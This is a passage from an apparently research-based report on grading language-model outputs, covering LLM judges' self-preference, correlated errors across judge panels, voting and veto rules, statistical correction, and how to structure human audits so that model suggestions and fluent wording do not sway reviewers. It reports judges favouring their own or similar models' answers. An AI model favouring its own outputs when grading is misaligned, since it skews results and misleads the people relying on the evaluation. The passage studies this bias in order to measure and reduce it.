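The reference has to be correct, but it doesn't have to be written by a person. On questions that GPT-4o had solved, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which annotators had verified. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to make them wrong, so a wrong reference is worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions.

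The same experiment shows that a judge can still favor its own answers when it has only one question to answer. On average, the judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, with or without a reference. The gap was largest when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference, and expert references narrowed it.

Some of that gap probably comes from poor judgement. A judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it got wrong, while other models' wrong answers include some to questions it can solve. Comparing wrong answers to the same question, as Roytburg and colleagues did, would separate poor judgement from self-preference.

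### Which designs have evidence on self-preference

Among these experiments, only Yang and colleagues' test of a forced-choice prompt measured self-preference before and after the change. Krumdick and colleagues measured self-preference in judges that considered correctness alone, but did not compare them with holistic judges. Their results show that the bias can survive a narrow question, but not whether the narrow question reduced it. GPT-5's leniency towards its own programs also suggests that the bias can survive, since each of its verdicts concerned one specific test.

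The evidence for the other designs is about agreement with human graders. Soumik compared prompts on that agreement and on preferences for style and length. Dev and colleagues tested separate calls only for how closely the scores matched experts' scores, and Feuer and colleagues only for their effect on scores and rankings. The argument that separate calls reduce self-preference is therefore still an inference from how language models use their context.

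Yang and colleagues' pairs of equally good responses could be used to test this directly. Each judge could compare the same pairs using a holistic prompt, a forced-choice prompt and a separate call for each criterion, with code counting the votes. Judging five criteria separately in both orders would take ten calls per pair instead of two. For a benchmark that measures only correctness, asking one question about accuracy and providing a verified reference answer would cost much less and be better supported by evidence.

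## Do judges from different model families correct one another?

Judges from different model families correct some of one another's mistakes, including part of a single judge's self-preference. They do little about mistakes that most models make, and such mistakes are common. In one test, the votes of nine judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Evaluators commonly used GPT-4 as the only judge when *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. For factual questions, each judge compared an answer with a reference answer, and the majority decided. The table shows agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of questions.

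| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. But it was barely better than its best member, and on HotpotQA it was slightly worse. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was also due in large part to the prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

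The panel's scores were also more even-handed. On one set of questions, the gap between the panel's scores and people's scores varied less from model to model than it did for any other judge (a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5). In a separate ranking of chatbots, GPT-4 as judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while people ranked it fourth.

### What each rule does to errors

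The simplest alternative to a panel is one judge from a family unrelated to the models under test. It has no answers of its own to favour, but nothing corrects its other mistakes. With several judges, an evaluator has to choose a rule for combining their verdicts. A majority panel accepts an answer if more than half of its members do, and a unanimous panel only if all of them do. Under a minority veto, a set number of objections, such as two out of five, is enough to reject an answer. Statistical adjustment instead corrects a model's total score for the judges' known error rates.

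Suppose each judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If three judges make their mistakes independently, the majority accepts a wrong answer when two or three of them do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The majority's error rate on wrong answers is 10.4%, about half that of one judge. Now suppose the three judges share a blind spot. All of them accept the same 15% of wrong answers, and they err independently on the rest. Each still accepts 20% overall, so its error rate e on the remaining 85% is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. The majority's error rate becomes:

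0.15 + 0.85 × (3e²(1 − e) + e³) = 0.158

The table compares the rules, with correct answers rejected independently throughout.

| Rule | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Three judges, all must accept | 27.1% | 0.8% | 15.0% |
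| Five judges, any two can veto | 8.1% | 0.7% | 15.0% |

A majority vote reduces both kinds of error. Unanimity almost eliminates independent false acceptances, but it rejects more than a quarter of the correct answers. A veto by two out of five judges protects about as well and rejects far fewer correct answers, but it needs two more judges. None of these rules can get below 15% in the last column, because no judge rejects those answers.

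### How many mistakes do models share?

The main objection to panels is that real judges are closer to the last column than to the one before it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

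Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the overlap. The questions came from MMLU, where Gema and colleagues found many errors. If the key is wrong and two strong models both give the right answer, the scoring counts that as a shared mistake.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct if the judge had given it too. The inflation was especially large for models from the judge's own company. Stronger models scored too low, because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

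A judge from a different model family can still favour some models over others. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key. They measured how similar two models were by how much more often the two gave the same answer than independent models of equal accuracy would. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

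Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, better judges will make fewer mistakes, but a panel will correct a smaller share of those mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains. Nine judges from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The oracle label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics:

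effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, every judge counts as a full vote, and if φ is 1, the whole panel counts as one vote. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as about 2.6 votes.

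The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that a panel of independent judges with similar error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although identifying that judge requires labelled data.

Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the total to 1.93 effective votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the label is only the most popular human answer. However, the number of effective votes was almost the same (1.99) on a test of choosing the better of two responses, where the correct choice was fixed in advance.

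A larger panel did not help either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes on the same kind of task. They did raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points when they took a panel of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of the strongest with weaker models that made different mistakes. The gain is small, and finding the right replacements takes labelled data.

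### Unanimous panels and vetoes

Requiring unanimity suits tasks where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested it on queries in SQL, the standard database language. Six open models each wrote queries for 82 requests, and the same six then served as judges in every combination. The researchers obtained oracle labels by running each query on ten databases and comparing the results with those of a human-written query.

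Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three still accepted nearly all the correct queries and somewhat fewer of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. Panels that included weaker models tended to do worse. Most of the six models answered almost every request correctly, so the false-acceptance rates are based on relatively few wrong queries. The study did not test a majority rule for comparison.

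In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore tested majority votes and vetoes on a task that code cannot grade. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

The judges accepted almost all the feedback. Most had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. Since about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge that accepted every item would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

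A majority vote did not reduce this leniency, with a true negative rate of 19.2%. Rejecting an item when at least four of the 14 judges voted against it raised the true negative rate to 30.9%, with a true positive rate of 95.5%. The researchers also used each method to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid. The table shows each method's largest error across the labelled models.

| Method | Largest error (percentage points) |
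|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Statistical adjustment, using labels for five models | 1.2 |

Missing verdicts caused much of the majority vote's poor performance. The judges gave no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, and because the majority vote required eight votes to accept an item, each missing verdict counted as an objection. The veto counted only actual objections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it.

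The veto's error is small because its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances largely cancel out. In 1,000 pieces of feedback with 75 invalid ones, the veto would wrongly reject about 42 valid items and wrongly accept about 52 invalid ones. The estimated share of valid feedback would be 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%. For a model whose feedback was only half valid, the same error rates would give an estimate of 82%. The threshold of four also came from the human labels, so another task might need a different one.

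About a quarter of the invalid feedback passed all 14 judges, so even a rule that let any single judge veto an item would have accepted that feedback.

### Adjusting each judge

The remedy that Jain and colleagues recommend is to estimate how lenient each judge is and correct for it. If g is the share of a model's outputs that are really valid, a judge should accept this share of them:

share accepted = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

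TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. Suppose they are 96% and 25%, and the judge accepts 94.4% of a model's outputs. Solving for g gives (0.944 − 0.75) / 0.21, or about 92%. Because the denominator is so small, the estimate would rise by almost five percentage points if the judge accepted one more output in every hundred.

Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting the equation to all 14 judges and 14 models at once and using the human labels to anchor it. The largest error was 15.8 points without labels. It matched the veto's with labels for one model and fell to 1.2 points with labels for five. Labelling the five models that did not already have labels took about 200 hours of human work.

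The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it assesses. Self-preference violates that assumption, so correcting for a judge's average leniency would not remove the favouritism. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each judge separately for each model, which requires more labels.

A simpler adjustment is to give better judges more weight. In *CAREBench*, weights based on human labels raised a three-judge panel's agreement with people from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.55. In Kohli's test, weighting judges by their accuracy added only 0.2 percentage points to the panel's score of 72.0%, because weighting cannot add information that all the judges lack.

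Two other methods use the panel's agreement in place of human labels. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer the same prompts and judge one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's votes produced a separate set of Elo ratings. The researchers then trained a small neural network to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten by changing how much each vote counted. The change depended partly on how closely the two answers resembled the judge's own.

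On 100 new prompts, UDA raised the judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so anyone who can run all ten would do better to average those ratings. UDA's advantage is that it improves the individual judges.

The adjustment also reduced apparent self-preference. Before, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. Some of this reduction is automatic, since the training pulls each judge towards the others.

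Agreement among judges does not guarantee accuracy. In another experiment, when Zhang and colleagues removed the comparison with the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51. The researchers call this a "false consensus" and acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between models to retrain the judges. The method, Genii, has a group of models poll one another about their judgements and trains each model on the results. Judges trained this way outperformed judges trained on human-labelled examples, and models improved even when weaker ones answered the polls. The paper's 2025 version reports that prompting judges to find and correct their own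 biases could instead make them less accurate. Since Genii improved accuracy, the models learned more than to agree with one another, but polling does not train them to drop a preference they all share.

### One judge's favouritism and a shared taste

Panels can dilute self-preference because usually only one member has a reason to favour a given answer. Suppose three independent judges each accept 20% of wrong answers, except that judge A accepts 40% of its own. A's self-preference is 20 percentage points. The majority accepts one of A's wrong answers if both other judges accept it, or if A and exactly one of them do:

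0.2² + 0.4 × (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.168

The majority accepts 16.8% of A's wrong answers and 10.4% of everyone else's, so A's advantage shrinks from 20 points to 6.4.

Majority voting cancels random errors but strengthens a preference that all three judges share. If each judge independently accepts 40% of wrong answers in a familiar style and 20% of other wrong answers, the majority accepts 35.2% of the first group and 10.4% of the second. The familiar style's advantage grows from 20 points with a single judge to 24.8 points with the majority vote.

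Experiments support the first calculation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a majority vote by judges from five families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on an instruction-following test. The panel was at least as accurate as its members. Most of the improvement came from including good judges, and less from including different families.

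The mix of families still affects the results. *Who Judges Matters* reports that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that weighted four families equally. Equal weight is fair only to models from those families, because a model from a fifth family would have no related judge to favour it.

None of these panel studies directly measures shared preferences, but Soumik's judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favoured markdown, so a majority vote among them probably would too. Models trained on one another's outputs may share many other tendencies. Sending the panel's disagreements to human reviewers would not reveal a shared preference, because it would not cause the judges to disagree.

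## How should a human audit be structured so that wording does not decide it?

Reviewers should work out the answer themselves before they read anyone's explanation of it. They should support every verdict with a source, a calculation or the exact location of the error. They should not know who wrote the answer they are reviewing or how an LLM judge scored it. No published experiment appears to have tested all these rules together. The evidence is strongest for choosing reviewers who know the subject and for hiding a model's suggestions until they have decided.

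### Marking errors instead of giving scores

Machine translation provides the main test of structured error marking. Under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), reviewers highlight each error in a translation, name its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and rate it as major or minor. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one only makes the text less clear or pleasant. A formula then gives each segment (one or more sentences) a score:

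score = 5 × major errors + minor errors

Lower scores are better. A smooth translation with one misleading mistranslation scores 5, and an accurate one with three awkward phrases scores 3. Good prose cannot offset the mistranslation, though it might if the rater judged by overall impression.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tried the scheme on translations from the 2020 competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. They took ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, including some by people. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors, with three marking each segment. The translators could read the whole document but did not know which system had translated it.

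For comparison, crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals rated the translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6. WMT's own ratings came from researchers and translators for German and from crowdworkers for Chinese. The table gives the rank of six of the ten German translations under each method.

| German translation | WMT ratings | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
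|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human, heavily paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The paraphrased translation is the clearest case of wording affecting the verdict. Linguists reworded a human translation as much as they could, and it still had fewer errors than any machine translation, but the WMT raters put it last. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. For Chinese, the WMT ranking correlated negatively with the ranking from error marking. The only human translation that WMT rated came last of nine, while the professionals who marked errors put it second of ten.

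The reviewers' expertise seems to explain more of this than the error marking does, because professionals using the plain scale produced almost the same rankings as those marking errors. The two professional methods differed more on individual segments, where their correlation was only about 0.5. An audit judges individual items, so the choice of method could matter more for an audit than for a ranking, although the correlation does not show which method was right.

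Error marking also lets an auditor separate accuracy from style afterward, by leaving fluency errors out of the total if only correctness matters. Among the seven machine systems for German, eTranslation ranked first on fluency but fourth on accuracy.

### How much do professionals miss?

Later studies found that professionals often mark different errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared three rounds of professional marking on the same WMT translations. Agreement on scores was well below 0.667, a common threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement on the location of errors was at most 0.51, which means that only about half of one reviewer's marks overlapped with another's. Agreement was higher for major errors (0.45) than for minor ones (0.33), and lower still for awkward style (0.19).

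These figures support using a short form that focuses on serious factual errors. Annotators should also find it easier to agree on most benchmark questions than on a translation, since those questions have one intended answer. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar scheme to translated evaluation data, but it uses only one annotator per language, so it cannot measure how closely two annotators would agree.

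People find many more errors on a second pass. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to revise finished error marks. Translators revising their own marks added errors equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese and 41% for German. Those revising a colleague's marks added 59% and 55%. These were professionals doing familiar work, so an auditor should not assume that one pass is enough, especially under a time limit like the five minutes for *Humanity's Last Exam*.

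Several people working separately also do better than one. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, people checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority verdict, from an average of 5.5 people per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. Practice also helped, and individual accuracy was 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of people.

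Two reviewers are a cheaper arrangement. Suppose each catches 80% of clumsy errors and 50% of fluent ones, and the audit investigates an item if either objects. If they work independently, they catch this share of the fluent errors between them:

1 − 0.5² = 0.75

For clumsy errors, the chance that at least one of the two reviewers catches the error is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The gap in detection between clumsy and fluent errors narrows from 30 percentage points to 21, and it would narrow less if both reviewers tend to miss the same fluent errors. The reviewers should record their verdicts before any discussion. Otherwise a confident reviewer could talk the other out of a correct objection, and nobody would know they had disagreed.

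### Seeing the model's verdict first

A reviewer who sees a model's label first tends to adopt it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers assigned themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. For the New York conversations, majorities who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. In groups that saw GPT-4's labels first, majorities chose 81–87% of them, even when the screen said that the suggestions came from AI.

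If the assisted groups kept the 40% that people would have chosen anyway, they also accepted most of the rest:

(0.81 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.68

The upper end of the range gives 0.78, so people accepted roughly 70–80% of the labels that an unassisted majority would have left out.

Showing reviewers an LLM judge's verdict can lead them to defer to it, which makes the judge look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge has accepted 20 wrong answers, and a reviewer working alone would reject 12 of them. If seeing the judge's verdict makes the reviewer drop 70% of those objections, the audit finds about 4 errors instead of 12. Schroeder and colleagues measured the same effect on GPT-4's apparent performance. Its F1 score, for which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 against unassisted human labels to 0.79 against assisted ones, although GPT-4's own labels had not changed.

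The task was subjective, so the unassisted labels were not necessarily better, but the assisted labels cannot independently test GPT-4. They also look more reliable than they are. All five people agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they had no suggestions, and with 38% when the screen highlighted those labels beforehand.

Professionals resist suggestions better, but not completely. Riley and colleagues added false error marks to correct passages and did not tell the translators where any of the marks came from. On average, translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese and 24.8% for German. One German translator left 78.8% unchanged. The test used only one document per language pair.

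A model's suggestions can also improve a human review. Riley and colleagues found that translators who started from a model's error marks came closer to the revised human marks than those who started without any. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), error marks from a GPT-4-based tool raised the correlation between two translators' scores from 0.376 to 0.533. However, the translation system that ranked first in this evaluation also used GPT-4. It may have been the best, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign of bias and advise against using the method to evaluate automatic metrics, an objection that also applies to auditing an LLM judge.

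Reviewers' accuracy depends on what they are shown. Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help on 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Search results and quotations from web pages raised people's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the AI's own verdict was right (from 71.3% to 79.3%) and did no harm when it was wrong (61.5% and 64.0%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong. After people had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full version with reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their overall accuracy.

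An audit can therefore give reviewers source documents, preferably chosen by someone other than the judge, and keep the judge's reasoning hidden. If the judge might catch something the reviewers missed, they can see its verdict after recording their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) follows this order, and an expert then settles disagreements. In one case, the model correctly applied the label "vegetarian", which people had overlooked, to an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The final record should keep the first verdict and the revised one, because only the first is independent of the judge.

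### Reviewers who use a model themselves

Hiding the judge's verdict is not enough if reviewers ask a language model for the answer. The best-known evidence comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023). *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* reran a summarising task on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and estimated, from keystrokes and a program that recognises synthetic text, that 33–46% of workers had used a language model. Summarising suits language models unusually well, so the figure may not apply to audits, and it is too old to describe current habits. But anyone paid per item still has an incentive to use a model.

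If a reviewer consults the model that serves as judge, the audit compares the judge with itself. Consulting a different model is only slightly better, because models share many mistakes. Asking reviewers to cite a source helps, because a reviewer who opens the source has evidence besides the model's answer. A citation does not prove that the reviewer read the source, so the audit lead should open some of the cited sources too.

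Selecting reviewers by their agreement with a model can also bring the model's opinion into an audit. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts labelled with the features they mention, compared its annotators with a language model, removed two who often disagreed with it, and replaced their 30 records with the model's labels. This was reasonable because a manual check confirmed that both had misunderstood the task, and only 30 of 5,440 records were affected. As a general rule, though, it would remove reviewers who disagree with the model because they are right. A test for selecting reviewers should use questions whose answers come from experts, proofs or executed code.

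### An audit form for one question

*STAIR-AIG* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a review form for exam questions written by language models. Reviewers rate the passage, the question and the answer choices separately, each from "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", and can add comments. One expert used it on 24 questions and was stricter than four OpenAI models, one of which gave almost everything full marks. Separate ratings help locate a problem, but "satisfied" does not show whether the reviewer checked anything, so a form for factual questions should require evidence.

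The reviewer's instructions can be short:

1. Answer the question before you open the answer key. If you cannot, write "could not verify". This does not count as a pass.
2. Give a source and the relevant passage, or show your calculation.
3. Open the key and decide whether it is correct. You cannot change your answer to step 1 after this.
4. Open the contributor's explanation. If the key or the explanation is wrong, copy the first false statement.
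5. Comment on the wording last. Poor style is not an error unless it changes the meaning.
6. Do not ask a language model for the answer or discuss the item until both reviewers have finished.

Suppose the question is "In which city did Australia's federal parliament sit in 1920?" and the key is "Canberra". The contributor explains: "Australia chose the Canberra area for its capital in 1908 and began building in 1913. By 1920, Parliament was therefore sitting in the new city." The explanation is clear, and its first sentence is true. A completed form might look like this:

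| Field | What the reviewer can see | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | Question | Melbourne |
| Evidence | Question | Parliament's official history: it met in Melbourne from 1901 and moved to Canberra in 1927 |
| Is the key correct? | Question and key | No |
| First false statement | Question, key and explanation | "By 1920, Parliament was therefore sitting in the new city." |
| Other defensible answers | Question, key and explanation | None. The question asks where Parliament sat, not which site the law had chosen |
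| Wording | Everything | Clear |
| Time and tools | Everything | 8 minutes, parliamentary website, no language model |

The order of the fields matters more than their number, because a general impression can affect even a separate answer about accuracy. Hosking and colleagues suspected this of their crowdworkers. A reviewer who has already written "Melbourne" has a specific reason to doubt an explanation for a different answer, however well it reads. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Extending this result to reviewers who read a human contributor's fluent explanation is an inference.

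When a question depends on a document, table or program, reviewers need to see all of it. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) makes this case for translation, where raters can catch some errors only by reading the surrounding sentences.

### Planted errors

Even a careful form may leave some fluency bias, which planted errors can measure. Before the audit, someone who is not a reviewer prepares questions with answer keys known to be wrong and writes a fluent and a clumsy explanation for each. Each reviewer sees only one version of each planted question, chosen at random and mixed in with the real questions. The audit's fluency bias is the share of planted errors that reviewers miss when the explanation is fluent minus the share they miss when it is clumsy.

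If reviewers miss 12 of 40 fluent errors and 6 of 40 clumsy ones, the estimated bias is 30% − 15%, or 15 percentage points. With so few items, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points, so the true bias could be zero. If several audits with the same rules together covered 160 errors of each kind and found the same miss rates, the margin would fall to about 9 points. The planted set also needs correct questions in both styles as controls.

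Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because obvious nonsense tests only whether people are paying attention, not whether good prose can mislead them. Zouhar and colleagues inserted nonsense into translations, such as "squirrels are never" in a sentence about postponing a meeting. Unaided translators marked the nonsense only 56% of the time but scored the damaged translation below the intact one in 86% of cases, so they often noticed that something was wrong without marking where. Translators who started from an AI's error marks, which deliberately left out the nonsense, marked it 71% of the time, so the suggestions did not make them less attentive to such errors.

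The results for individual reviewers are also useful, because the translator who kept 78.8% of the false marks would have been hard to identify from ordinary work. After the audit, the lead should remove every planted question so that none enters the benchmark.

### Vague rules and real disputes

Two reviewers may disagree because the rubric is ambiguous or because experts hold different views on the subject. Komarla and Szymanski (2026) distinguish these causes in *MERCI Cards*, as part of a framework for evaluating AI systems in fields such as criminal justice. The team should revise an ambiguous rubric. If experts really disagree, the team should report the range of opinion, because rewriting the rubric until they agree would hide the dispute.

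The evidence reviewers cite on the form can help distinguish an unclear question from a real dispute. Suppose the question is "What was Australia's capital in 1920?" One reviewer answers Melbourne because Parliament sat there, and another answers Canberra because the law had already chosen its site. They agree on the facts and differ only on what "capital" means, so a clearer question would settle the matter. But two doctors who cite clinical guidelines that recommend different treatments have a real dispute. Their question has no single correct answer unless it names a guideline, so it should either name one or be removed from the scored set.

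If the evidence doesn't show why reviewers disagreed, the team can clarify the rule and give new items to reviewers who took no part in the discussion. If they agree much more often than the original reviewers did, the old rule was probably vague. Retesting the original reviewers would be less informative, since they may have learned to repeat the agreed answer.

Adding experts does not always resolve a dispute. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three experts reviewed 101 texts for which a language model and the existing human labels disagreed about distorted thinking. They saw both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model, and chose each about equally often. Agreement among the experts was low, with kappas of 0.44, 0.16 and 0.11. Hiding the source kept them from favouring people or models on principle, but it did not establish which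 label was correct. A majority vote would have made the resulting labels look more certain than they were.

Perfect agreement may mean that reviewers are ticking the same box by habit, so Komarla and Szymanski recommend checking any criterion on which every item receives the same score. They also calculate reliability separately for each criterion, so that easy agreement on format cannot hide disagreement about accuracy.

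### What it costs

Independent review can take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) hid a model's labels from two annotators. The work took about 50% longer and agreement fell slightly, and they went back to showing the labels. That was reasonable for labelling emotions in text, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit meant to test the model. Showing suggestions also doesn't always save much time. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators were no faster with them, and Zouhar and colleagues' translators needed 52 seconds per segment instead of 58.

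Most of the cost is skilled time. Suppose two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on 200 real questions and 40 planted ones, and a third expert spends 30 minutes on each of 30 disagreements:

(240 × 2 × 20 + 30 × 30) / 60 = 175 hours

The planted questions account for about 27 of those hours. Reviewers also need breaks, and the MQM guidelines recommend sessions of 30 minutes.

Having a second reviewer check only a sample takes less time. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023) required annotators of translation errors to score at least 95% on a 100-item test before they started. A second professional then relabelled 10% of the data without seeing the first labels, and the two sets matched at a rate of 0.97. In the example above, giving only 24 questions a second review would save 72 hours, not counting the effect of any change in the number of disagreements. The sample would show roughly how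 often the reviewers differ, but any errors the first reviewer missed in the other 216 questions would remain.

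## How can checks, judges and reviewers be combined in one workflow?

A sensible workflow starts with code, which checks whatever it can settle. LLM judges unrelated to the tested model then assess the remaining answers, one criterion at a time, and human reviewers examine the answers on which the judges disagree. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree, because the judges may share a mistake. The reviewers' labels can then be used to correct each model's score, as long as each model's answers are sampled separately and the labels are sound. No published study appears to have compared the whole workflow with its parts.

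### The order of the steps

| Step | What it settles | What it leaves for later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checks | Answers that match the key, and programs that fail a sound test | Answers that may be right in a form the code does not recognise |
| Single-axis judges | Answers on which all the judges agree | Disagreements and missing verdicts |
| Human review | Disagreements between judges | Disputes that experts cannot resolve |
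| Random audit | How often the earlier verdicts are wrong | Scores to correct and faults to repair |

Code checks run first because they cost little to run and fluent prose does not affect them. The reviewers in the last two steps work out their own answers and record a verdict before they see the judges' verdicts.

A benchmark that compares models from many developers cannot have one panel of judges that is unrelated to all of them. Evaluators can drop a judge whenever an answer comes from its own family, but then different panels score different models, and one panel may be harsher than another. Evaluators can also keep the same panel and measure its errors separately for each model. Both options require human labels for answers from every model.

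### Mistakes on which the judges agree

Suppose three judges assess 1,000 answers, 600 correct and 400 wrong. Each judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Sixty of the wrong answers contain an error that all three judges overlook, and the judges' other mistakes are independent.

| Judges' verdicts | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All accept | 437 | 60 |
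| They disagree | 162 | 57 |
| All reject | 1 | 283 |

Even if human reviewers resolve all 219 disagreements perfectly, the 60 shared mistakes remain. They make up 12% of the answers that all three judges accepted, so a random sample of 100 of those answers should contain about 12 mistakes. This rate is plausible because Kohli's nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time when they all agreed.

The sample also gives an estimate of the model's score. Suppose reviewers examine every disagreement, 100 of the unanimous acceptances and 50 of the unanimous rejections. They find that 162 of the disputed answers, 88 of the 100 accepted ones and none of the 50 rejected ones are correct. Weighting each group by its size gives

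(162 + 0.88 × 497 + 0 × 284) / 1,000 = 0.60

The margin of error is about 3 percentage points. It would be about 4 if reviewers did the same 369 reviews on randomly chosen answers.

Measuring the judges only on disagreements makes them look less accurate than they are, because their mistakes are more common there than in the full set. In this example, each judge would appear to have a true positive rate of 63% and a true negative rate of 65%, when the real rates are 90% and 80%.

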